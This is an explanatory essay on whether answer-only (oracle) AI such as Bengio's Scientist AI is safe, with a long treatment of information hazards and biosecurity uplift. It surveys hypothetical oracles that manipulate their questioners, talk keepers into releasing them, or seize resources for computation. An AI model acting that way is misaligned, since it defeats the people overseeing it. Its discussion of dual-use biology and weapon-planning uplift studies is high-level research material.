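# Whether answer-only AI is safe when the answers themselves are hazardous

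## What answer-only AI is and why it is thought to be safe

Answer-only AI is an AI system that affects the world only through the answers people read. Researchers also call it an oracle, or non-agentic AI. Agentic AI, by contrast, pursues goals by taking actions, such as running software or placing orders. The idea of answer-only AI comes from AI safety research, where a long-standing worry is that a machine much more capable than people, acting on badly specified goals, could do irreversible damage. A machine that only answers questions would leave every action to people.

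Restricting an AI to answering questions addresses the risk of what the AI itself might do, but a reader could still use some of its answers to cause serious harm, because those answers are true.

### The oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They were concerned that a superintelligent system would have the power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than researchers expected, so they tried a narrower version, the oracle, which also raised difficulties. According to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*, they examined physical confinement, ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, and the psychological weaknesses it might exploit in its questioners. They cautiously concluded that oracles are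 probably safer than AI systems that are free to act.

Bostrom took up the oracle again in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15*, gives a calculator as an example of a narrow oracle that already outperforms people. The guide also notes that an oracle might be either a tool with no goals or a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Much of the later debate depends on this distinction.

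If the oracle is a confined agent, each answer is an action it can take. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argued that most such oracles would be motivated to gain control by manipulating their users through their answers, and proposed two designs to remove that motive. The counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will read it, so it gains nothing by swaying readers. The low-bandwidth oracle can transmit only limited information, which leaves little room for persuasion. Both oracles still have an incentive to give helpful answers.

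Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that an oracle without goals was possible. In LessWrong's summary of his *Dreams of Friendliness*, a system could believe many things, few of them correct. Finding the correct ones takes selection, which amounts to optimisation towards a goal. Extra computing power would serve that goal, so a system built only to answer questions might, in the extreme case, convert the matter around it into computing hardware. This last step is weak, because a process can select accurate answers without favouring a world where accuracy is easier to achieve, provided nothing in its construction rewards it for changing the world. Whether anyone can build a capable system that way is an engineering question, and the Scientist AI is one attempt to answer it.

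### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal, leads the best-known current effort to build an answer-only system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing any goal of its own. The paper breaks agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, no matter how intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier (a program that sorts items under labels) lacks it if its developers train it only to match the data. If they artificially count one label double, the classifier acquires a preference. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge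 and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it) to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one of these would deal with most of the risk. The Scientist AI keeps intelligence, but its designers aim to eliminate goal-directedness and minimize affordances. They restrict both, although restricting one might be enough, because agency comes in degrees and safety engineering calls for redundancy.

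The system has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories that would explain the observations it has received, and gives each theory a weight. The weight rises with how well the theory fits the data and falls with the length of its description:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

Ten extra bits of description therefore divide a theory's starting weight by 1,024. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. In principle, it averages the theories' predictions by weight. Suppose two theories start with the same weight and explain the evidence about a new drug equally well, but one puts the chance of liver damage at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent. The system should report 50 percent. An ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and report its figure with unwarranted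 confidence.

Exact averaging usually takes too much computation. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it rained is easy, but working backwards from wet grass to rain means weighing snow, sprinklers and every other cause. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to Go, whose rules fit on one page although no computer can work out perfect play. They would therefore train a neural network in advance, on examples that the world model generates, to approximate the result quickly. To express probabilities in a form people can read, the network can learn to produce candidate answers, along with supporting explanations, in proportion to how probable the answers are.

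Two further choices guard against hidden aims. The system treats a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and separately estimates whether the sentence is true. This lets it learn from human writing without imitating the people who wrote it. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so identical queries get the same result.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the proposal into a formal safety argument. Its central requirement is that training should adjust the predictor only for its fit to a fixed body of data, and never for what happened after people read its predictions. This is a direct reply to Yudkowsky's argument, since training then selects for accuracy but gives no reward for making the world more predictable. Under stated assumptions, they prove a bound:

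probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose the possible predictors are sorted, before training, into groups with about the same error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. The argument for expecting both numbers to be small is that a dangerous predictor would have to make many errors that all serve one plan. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, so the proof is only as strong as that argument. The step that separates claims from facts also has no finished algorithm yet, only a list of requirements.

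### Two kinds of harm

All this work addresses harm that comes from the system's own aims. A system with a goal might deceive its operators, manipulate its users or resist being switched off, because doing so helps it reach the goal. The early oracle papers discuss how to contain such a system, and the Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid creating one.

A different harm occurs when a person acts on a correct answer. This can happen even if the system has no aims and makes no mistake. Writers on oracles saw the possibility early. Grace's guide notes Bostrom's point that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended, and Yudkowsky remarked that human beings already have enough trouble controlling their technologies. Neither observation changed the designs much. A counterfactual oracle that has no incentive to manipulate anyone can still give a malicious user a useful answer. The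 low-bandwidth oracle offers some accidental protection because a very short answer cannot carry long instructions, but it can still settle the one question a project depends on.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2025 Scientist AI paper, writing that their design is "intended to prevent accidental loss of control" and that preventing misuse will take further measures. They warn that a user could exploit the system's theories and inferences directly, for example to design biological weapons, explosives or propaganda. A user could also turn the system into an agent, deliberately or not, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the advice and feeding the results back as new observations. They propose guardrails, including a second copy of the Scientist AI that screens questions and answers, along with security around the system and legal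 controls. They stress that technical solutions alone cannot mitigate any of these risks.

The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues excludes harm by people who intentionally deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways, along with harm from honest mistakes. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, repeats the exclusion in plain language in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In *Introducing LawZero*, however, Bengio listed intentional misuse among the dangers that the organisation's research should help to reduce.

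It would also be hard to extend the proof to readers, because the argument makes harm improbable only when the harm requires a long series of coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot harm many users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any single such error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000), a figure they offer only as an illustration. A reader with bad intentions, however, may need only one correct answer to cause harm.

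According to the 2025 paper, one advantage of the Scientist AI is that more computing power should make it both more accurate and safer, since better predictions leave less room for hidden aims. But better predictions are also more useful to a hostile reader. Because the system has no stake in outcomes, it has no reason to deceive a user, but it also has no reluctance to help one, so any refusal has to come from rules that people build around it.

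The two harms are not entirely separate. Bengio and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that misalignment, a mismatch between a system's behaviour and what its developers and users intend, may play a part when a malicious user extracts dangerous knowledge despite a model's safety training. A predictor with no tendency to please its users might be somewhat harder to manipulate this way, but it would still answer an ordinary, direct question correctly unless something blocked the answer before it reached the user.

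### The case in five premises

A case for answer-only AI that covers both harms needs more than the absence of aims. It can rest on five premises:

1. A system that takes no action causes no harm.
2. A true answer adds little to what a reader could already do.
3. Someone can recognise the dangerous answers.
4. Developers can trim, delay or restrict those answers without losing their value.
5. The restriction holds because nobody else supplies the answer.

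The first premise is a stronger version of the intuition behind the oracle than its serious advocates defend. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system without agency avoids most of the ways in which people could lose control of it. Such a system could still do harm through its readers. If "causes no harm" means only that the system does nothing harmful itself, the premise is close to true by definition but doesn't address harm done through readers. If it means that no harm follows from the system's use, the premise needs support from the other four.

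The second premise would be enough by itself. If answers never gave a dangerous reader much that the reader lacked, nobody would need to recognise or restrict them. But this premise is hard to reconcile with the reason for building such a system. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", and a system that does so must tell researchers things they could not easily have found out. A defender has to explain why its answers would greatly help honest researchers but give little help to dishonest ones. There may be good explanations, for instance that harmful projects usually fail for reasons no answer can fix, but these are empirical claims that the system's design cannot establish.

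If the second premise fails for some answers, the remaining three must all hold for those answers. Recognising a dangerous answer achieves nothing if the only remedy destroys its value to medicine, and even a careful restriction achieves little if another source soon gives the same answer. The fifth premise also tends to fail where the second holds. When an answer is already widely available, the fifth is false, but the second is probably true and the restriction was never needed. The hard cases are answers that would add something substantial and that more than one source could provide.

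### Why the life sciences are a fair test

Biologists, and those who fund and publish their research, have faced such cases for more than twenty years. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Much of biology fits that description, since knowing how a disease spreads can help people either stop it or spread it. A narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), covers the small part of this work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. In the United States, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on dual-use research. It can recommend that a journal publish, change or withhold a study, but it does not make the decision.

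The comparison is fair because a scientific paper is also answer-only. It has no goals, takes no action, and can cause harm only through someone who reads it. Editors, funders and governments still needed to review such papers for danger, so the first premise did not settle the matter. Their reviews raised the other four premises as practical questions. They had to judge what a hostile reader would gain from a finding, whether a reviewer could spot the danger, whether a shortened version would still be useful, and whether another laboratory would soon publish the same result. They had to make most of these judgements before release, because nobody can take back a published finding.

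Bengio and colleagues also point to this field, but their concern is loss of control over AI agents. They cite the management of dual-use research and gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties) as a precedent for acting cautiously when a risk is severe and its likelihood unknown.

The comparison has limits. Journal findings are usually new, whereas AI answers often draw on knowledge that is already public, which makes many of them less worrying. But a journal can spend months on a finished manuscript from named authors, while an AI system has seconds to answer a question from someone it may know nothing about. This makes it harder to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Expert reviewers with months to deliberate could not agree on whether a finding was dangerous, so an AI company should not expect an automatic check to decide this easily.

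## Information hazards: how a true answer can cause harm

Nick Bostrom, one of the early writers on oracles, described how information can be dangerous by itself, which challenges the first premise, that a system that takes no action causes no harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition applies whether or not the source has a motive or can act, so it covers a textbook, a scientific paper and an AI system.

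Bostrom catalogued these risks but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are. He sorted them first by how the information is conveyed, and five of his categories are relevant to answer-only AI.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader could develop without further help. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb was one. Merely showing that something is possible can have the same effect, because others then know that an attempt can succeed.

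An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has to search among countless methods, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens that search. If a country's defence debate concentrates on viruses, for example, an enemy may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. Clumsy suppression can also attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

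A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, sometimes without noticing, as when someone imitates a bad role model. A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks, which can leave an important field unstudied.

An AI system's answer can carry any of these hazards. It might supply a missing detail, suggest an approach, draw attention to one danger among many, or give the reader a worked example to imitate. Even a refusal can signal that the developer considers the question dangerous. Removing technical details from answers therefore deals with data hazards but leaves most of the others in place.

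### Falsehood, manipulation and dual use

Bostrom excluded false information from his definition. A person who wrongly believes that a cancer-causing drug is safe may come to harm, but a more accurate source would correct the error. Greater accuracy does not remove an information hazard, because the harm comes from information that is true. He also excluded orders, such as a dictator's proclamation of an invasion, because the harm comes from the command rather than the information it spreads.

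Manipulation by the system is a different hazard. Bostrom described a superintelligence that can only exchange text with its human keepers and persuades them to let it out. He classed this as an artificial intelligence hazard because the danger comes from the system's own ingenuity and goals. He had a separate category, the information infrastructure misuse hazard, for a system that works as specified but serves a harmful purpose. His example is a government database that an honest administration builds and a later, worse one uses against its citizens. An answer-only AI that gives a malicious user a correct answer falls into this second category. The designs in the previous section address the first by removing the system's motive to manipulate.

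Dual use describes the knowledge itself, whereas an information hazard is the risk that comes from spreading it. A dual-use finding poses little information hazard while it stays in one laboratory's files. Many information hazards have nothing to do with research. For example, a burglar who learns when a family will be away can use that fact to choose when to break in.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied the concept to biology, where they believed that information was becoming a greater security concern than physical materials. They objected to the usual framing of the problem as a tradeoff between openness and secrecy, because the danger depends on who might use the information as well as on the information itself. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw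 in a bank's software. Similarly, a biological finding that is useless to a lone terrorist might be dangerous in the hands of a hostile government.

The risk also depends on how many people might misuse an answer and how skilled they are. Lewis and colleagues argued that sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm when the adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but could be risky when they are many and unsophisticated, since most of them might never have found it alone. The developer of an AI system that anyone can use has to allow for both groups. It cannot judge an answer's risk from the text alone, and it usually knows less about the reader than a journal knows about its subscribers.

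They therefore recommended that scientists try to anticipate hazardous results before doing the work, compare how much a result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and release it in whatever way most disadvantages the malicious ones. All three recommendations assume that people can influence what happens between a finding and its use.

### Two demonstrations

Cello, Paul and Wimmer, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported in 2002 that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. The US Department of Defense had funded the research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Poliovirus*, and its publication intensified an existing debate about openness and national security.

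Specialists had little reason to be surprised. Research from the early 1980s had already established most of the principle, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The new study changed the policy debate because its authors did not need any live virus to begin with, which weakened the assumption that guarding samples was enough to keep a virus from people who would misuse it. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that the study was meant as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without first obtaining the actual pathogen.

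Many politicians disagreed. In July 2002 eight members of Congress introduced a resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 514* (2002), which condemned the journal for publishing what they called a "blueprint" for terrorists. They complained that the researchers were fully aware of the danger when they published, and that a harmless virus would have demonstrated the same principle. They also asked journals to adopt ethical standards and the executive branch to review its publication policies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 2.0* presents the resolution as typical of the first public reaction. The resolution seems to have stalled, since ProPublica's *H.RES.514* lists no major action after 3 September 2002.

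The sponsors described a data hazard, a set of instructions. But the change in policy thinking that Epstein and colleagues describe came from the idea, which a harmless virus would also have conveyed. Using a harmless virus would have met part of the objection, but it could also have weakened the warning, because officials might have found a harmless example easier to ignore. The warning did have an effect. Companies that make DNA to order developed ways to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, at first voluntarily, and the US government issued its first guidance on screening in 2010.

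Twenty years later, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, ran an experiment that more closely resembles answer-only AI. A Swiss arms control conference had asked the company to speak about how others might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those likely to be toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts how the researchers changed the software to favor toxic molecules instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

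The software did nothing more, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. When Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues published the result in 2022, they withheld operational details of their method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins recalled wondering whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, agreed with that decision because he thought they had an obligation to go no further once they could show that the threat existed. The researchers also briefed the White House science office.

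Experts disagreed about how much the experiment proved. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found theoretical possibilities unworkable in practice. She said regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology readily helped to produce weapons. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, replied that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up a weapons project.

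*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of methods for finding cancer drugs, notes that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect a tool built for medicine, but not that any particular molecule was as toxic as predicted. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard requires true information. Nobody knows how many of the predictions about new molecules were correct, so the list was at most a possible data hazard. But the tool was in fact easy to redirect, and publishing that created an idea hazard.

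This case matters for the first premise because any malice would have had to come from people. The software did pursue a high score, which is a very limited goal, but it had no stake in how its list was used and no means of making anything on it. It listed medicines or poisons depending on what people asked for. Only the researchers showed any reluctance, when they stopped.

### A warning that reached the wrong reader

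The best-documented attention hazard involves no technical detail. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's deputy leader, had sent to Atef on 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message, in which al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, had kept warning how easily people could make such weapons. The two men started a weapons programme the following month.

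That concern may have come from a television interview in November 1997, in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how many people the same amount of anthrax could kill. The Combating Terrorism Center also gives a rival explanation from George Tenet, a former CIA director, who dated al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

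Both accounts could be true, since the attack helped prompt Western warnings. Al-Zawahiri's version deserves some weight because he wrote it privately to a colleague while the plans were taking shape. But it explains how the group noticed biological weapons, and cannot show that the group would otherwise have overlooked them. Noticing them also did not mean the group could make them.

In an older example cited by Lewis and colleagues, Western powers publicly renounced biological warfare in the Geneva Protocol. Japanese officials inferred that those powers thought such weapons useful, and Japan developed its own. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, examined what happened after researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Reporters spelled out the implications, spreading hazardous but true information more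 efficiently than the horsepox paper would have alone.

These cases are a problem for any rule that permits an answer because its facts are public. Cohen, the diplomats and the reporters disclosed no secrets, but they chose what to emphasise. An AI system makes the same kind of choice whenever it ranks dangers or summarises a large literature in a paragraph. Silence would not have been safe either, because officials and doctors cannot prepare for a threat that nobody will describe.

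### The person between the answer and the harm

A defender of the first premise can accept all these cases and still deny that the system is responsible for the harm. In each case, a person understood the answer, made a plan and carried it out, without being deceived or forced. When a competent adult freely chooses to commit a crime, that adult is responsible, and we do not prosecute whoever wrote the chemistry textbook they used. Bostrom notes a version of this defence for the physicists who built the atomic bomb, which is that President Truman, not they, decided to use it. The defence looks even stronger for answer-only AI, because the physicists intended to make a weapon, whereas a system without aims has no intentions.

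This argument clears the system only because a system without aims cannot be guilty. The people who build and release it do have aims, and someone at the developer decides to offer answers to a certain kind of question to anyone who asks. The reader's choice does not cancel the developer's responsibility, because holding one person fully to blame does not reduce the blame others deserve. A murderer is fully responsible for the murder, and a dealer who supplied the gun knowing what it was for is fully responsible for supplying it.

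Most developers don't know anything like this about a particular user, so the reply to the free-choice argument depends on what they could foresee. The sponsors of the poliovirus resolution used this standard when they cited the researchers' awareness in their complaint. Bostrom applies it to the history of physics. Scientists who did basic research before the Second World War without imagining its consequences were perhaps excusably naive, but anyone who takes the same attitude today has that precedent to learn from and is more likely to be at fault.

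People's duties change as what they can foresee changes. Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb, thought he had been right to join the project while Germany might have built one first, but that he had failed morally by not reconsidering once that danger had passed. The drug-discovery researchers admitted that in decades of using computers to improve health, they had never thought about misuse. Now that they have published, other companies in their field can't say the same as easily.

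Scale makes the argument from foreseeability stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that one question in a million comes from somebody who intends serious harm and would gain from the answer. A librarian who answers 20,000 questions in a career has about a 2 percent chance of ever serving such a person. An AI system that answers 100 million questions a day would serve about 100 of them daily. Neither the librarian nor the developer has reason to suspect any particular person, but the developer can foresee that some users will intend harm. This is especially clear with a design such as the Scientist AI, which gives identical answers to identical questions, because answering one person means adopting a rule for everyone who asks the same thing.

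But a test based only on foreseeability and scale would rule out too much. The publisher of a popular chemistry textbook can also predict that some reader will misuse it, and few people think the publisher should stop. The textbook differs from a dangerous answer in how bad the worst outcome would be, how much the text contributes to it, and what honest readers would lose without it. How much AI contributes is an empirical question, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that AI has so far helped people more with digital tasks than with physical ones.

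The first premise may clear the system, but its developers still need a reason to think that its answers contribute little to any harm, or that withholding them would do more harm than good.

### What secrecy costs

In October 2002, less than three months after the poliovirus resolution, Ronald Atlas testified to a committee of the House of Representatives against withholding scientific information. He was president of the American Society for Microbiology, which published eleven journals. Atlas (2002) said in *Testimony of the American Society for Microbiology* that the best defence against anthrax or any other infectious disease is information in a form that scientists and officials can use. The findings that might help an attacker are often those researchers need to develop a vaccine, a drug or a test. He conceded that weapons designers might learn something from the published genomes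 of dangerous microbes, but he thought the genomes were far more valuable to legitimate researchers.

His second argument was that other scientists can check a result only if the paper tells them how to repeat the work. If editors cut the methods, mistakes survive and fraud becomes easier, so he insisted that journals print articles intact. Critics of openness also tended to overlook its security benefits. Openness helps governments tell whether another country's research is defensive, and prosecutors rely on published methods when they bring scientific evidence to court. Restrictions might not deter terrorists, in which case the public would lose the benefits of openness and gain nothing.

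Atlas illustrated the dilemma with a warning sign on a laboratory door. The sign protects the people who work there, but a thief could also use it to find the right door. Removing the sign would reduce the risk of theft and increase the risk to workers.

He did not argue for publishing everything. The society's own journals already gave extra scrutiny to papers on the most dangerous microbes and toxins, and an editor who was worried or unsure could refer a manuscript to someone more senior. But he warned that there was no agreed definition of dangerous information, and that nobody had the authority to decide what counted.

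Bostrom catalogued information hazards, but he also took the costs of secrecy seriously. He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that insiders value secrets partly for the status they confer. He also warned that the habit of seeking and reporting the truth is fragile, and that people who get used to convenient exceptions may lose it. He called this a norm hazard, and suggested that it might be the strongest reason for uncompromising openness.

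Secrecy seems to have done harm in the case of botulinum toxin. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases pending a treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also reduced the number of groups able to work on a treatment. It also kept the researchers best placed to correct errors in the report from doing so sooner. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked.

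Secrecy can also increase the risks from natural outbreaks and accidents. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, since withholding the findings from terrorists would also withhold them from people watching for dangerous natural strains. Well-meaning scientists can cause accidents by repeating risky work because nobody has told them about the risk.

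Only part of this case applies to AI. A whole field can test a published paper, correct it and prepare a defence, but a private answer from an AI system reaches one person. Nobody replicates it, and no defender learns what the user has learned, so the arguments from replication and public scrutiny lend it little support. The argument from medical need still applies in full, because a doctor with a poisoned patient needs the answer whatever its source. Refusals are also harder to challenge than editorial decisions. Scientists know exactly what a journal has cut from their paper and can appeal, but a doctor whom an AI system refuses may never find out whether the answer was dangerous or the question only sounded dangerous.

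## How much an answer adds to what a reader could already do

The second premise, that a true answer adds little to what a reader could already do, rests on two separate claims. One is that the information is already public, so an AI system only repeats what a patient reader could find. The other is that most people who tried to turn the information into a weapon would fail for lack of skill rather than lack of knowledge.

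Both claims are about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other sources they have. A chatbot that explains a procedure correctly gives no uplift to someone who would have learned it just as well from a textbook. Measuring uplift therefore means comparing people who have the system with similar people who don't.

### Information that is already public

In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the sceptics' case, quotes this conclusion. The paper reviews published research on models up to GPT-4 and Claude 3, and finds no good evidence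 that getting information from such models made an attack more likely than having access to the internet alone.

Refusing to state facts protects nobody if they appear on the first page of search results. But much public information is scattered across thousands of papers, many of them outdated or wrong, and a reader has to know enough to search for the right ones. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe the worry that a model might reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan, even if every fact in the plan is public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

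The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on models released up to October 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the report, a model can write a detailed laboratory procedure in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours, and it can adjust the procedure to the reader's level of knowledge.

The argument also applies only to knowledge that already exists. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to speed up discovery, and when it gives an answer nobody has published, its developers cannot defend the answer by saying that the reader could have found it in a library.

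### Skill that is hard to write down

The claim about skill has more historical support. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubted the practical importance of the drug-discovery experiment, and Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, studied past weapons programmes, partly by interviewing people who had worked in them. Both argue that most accounts of the threat give too much weight to materials and written instructions. In the programmes they examined, this knowledge belonged to particular people and teams, who had built it up over years of trial and error. Newcomers learned by working beside them, and a programme could lose the skill when a team broke up. Even governments with money, trained scientists and written records struggled to repeat work that had succeeded elsewhere.

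If trained teams with good documents struggled, a lone amateur with a chatbot should do worse. Peppin and colleagues similarly argue that gathering information is only an early step between intending harm and causing it, and that a person also needs equipment, materials and specialised training. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the required skills and access.

The usual reply is that the history concerns documents, and someone following a document has to figure out alone why an experiment failed. With an answering system, they can describe what happened, ask what went wrong, try the suggestion and ask again. Experienced colleagues give beginners this kind of help, which is part of how tacit knowledge spreads.

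Models are good at this kind of help, at least in tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked them about common problems in laboratory work and compared their answers with those of human experts. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025 every leading model the Institute tested outperformed them, and the best scored nearly twice as high as the experts. In the Institute's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed.

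This last result does not show that asking questions caused the success, because persistent or able people may both ask more questions and do better work. The Institute also published no figures for a comparison group in those studies. And a beginner can ask only about a problem they have noticed, whereas a colleague at the next bench may notice it first.

### Expected added harm

Suppose that answers do help a little. Whether that matters depends on how many people would use them to cause harm and how bad the result would be:

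expected added harm = number of ill-intentioned askers × rise in each one's chance of success × damage if one succeeds

In a hypothetical case, 100 people want to cause a disaster, and an AI system raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The system adds 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 expected disasters. If each disaster would kill 100,000 people, that is 2,000 additional expected deaths, although by far the most likely outcome is that nobody succeeds.

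Answers can multiply a risk even when most people lack the skill to act on them. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the person has a sound plan (a 1 in 10 chance), has the skill to carry it out (1 in 100) and gets past every other obstacle (1 in 10). The overall chance of success is then 1 in 10,000. If answers raise the chance of a sound plan to 3 in 10 and change nothing else, the overall chance triples to 3 in 10,000, even though lack of skill still stops 99 of every 100 people with a sound plan. The need for skill and the other obstacles keep the added risk to 2 in 10,000, but whether that is small enough depends on how much damage a successful attempt would do.

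The formula leaves out how the same answers benefit everyone else. It also holds the number of askers fixed, although easy access to answers might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried.

A trial with a few hundred people could not detect the change in this example. With 150 people in each group, the expected number of successes would be 0.015 without AI and 0.045 with it. About 94 percent of such trials would have no successes in either group. If all 150 AI users failed, researchers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate with AI was below about 2 percent, which is 200 times the starting rate of 1 in 10,000. They would need nearly 80,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise.

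Researchers cannot ethically ask anyone to try to cause a real disaster, so they measure something safer and more common, such as the quality of a written plan or success at a harmless laboratory task. They then have to judge what a change in that measure implies about a rare disaster.

### Studies of written plans

The first studies looked only at what people could find out and write down. In a 2023 classroom exercise, Emily Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training ask chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise had no comparison group, so nobody can tell what the students would have found with a search engine.

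In a study published in 2024, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, randomly assigned teams, 45 people in all, to plan a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from summer 2023. Experts then scored the plans, and the scores did not differ significantly. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large about 64 percent of the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tested GPT-4 in the same way on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant gain.

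The sceptics relied mainly on these studies in 2024. They were right that nobody had shown an effect, and they themselves criticised the small samples. But a small study that finds no significant difference cannot show that there is none. Peppin and colleagues claimed more than this evidence supports when they wrote that information from current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack.

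Later studies with larger samples have produced mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for a difficult laboratory task, compared with people using only the internet. The plausible range ran from 2.8 to 7.9, which excludes no effect. (Odds are successes divided by failures, so multiplying them by 4.7 would take a success rate from 20 percent to about 54 percent, not to 94.)

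Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran one of the largest exercises of this kind. They recruited 527 people with a little relevant education to write plans with or without an unreleased model, including 139 for the biological part. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. The researchers found no material uplift in biology. They found material uplift in one of the three other weapon categories, but a repeat test no longer showed it after Amazon changed the model and its filters.

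The biological result conflicts less with the Institute's than it first appears to. Gupta and colleagues asked for a plan covering a whole attack, whereas the Institute asked for one laboratory procedure. Gupta and colleagues also counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people improving an existing plan. A real but smaller gain could fail that test. Experts rated the instruction in 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology plans as at least as good as an expert's, so good advice may not have been enough to improve the plan as a whole.

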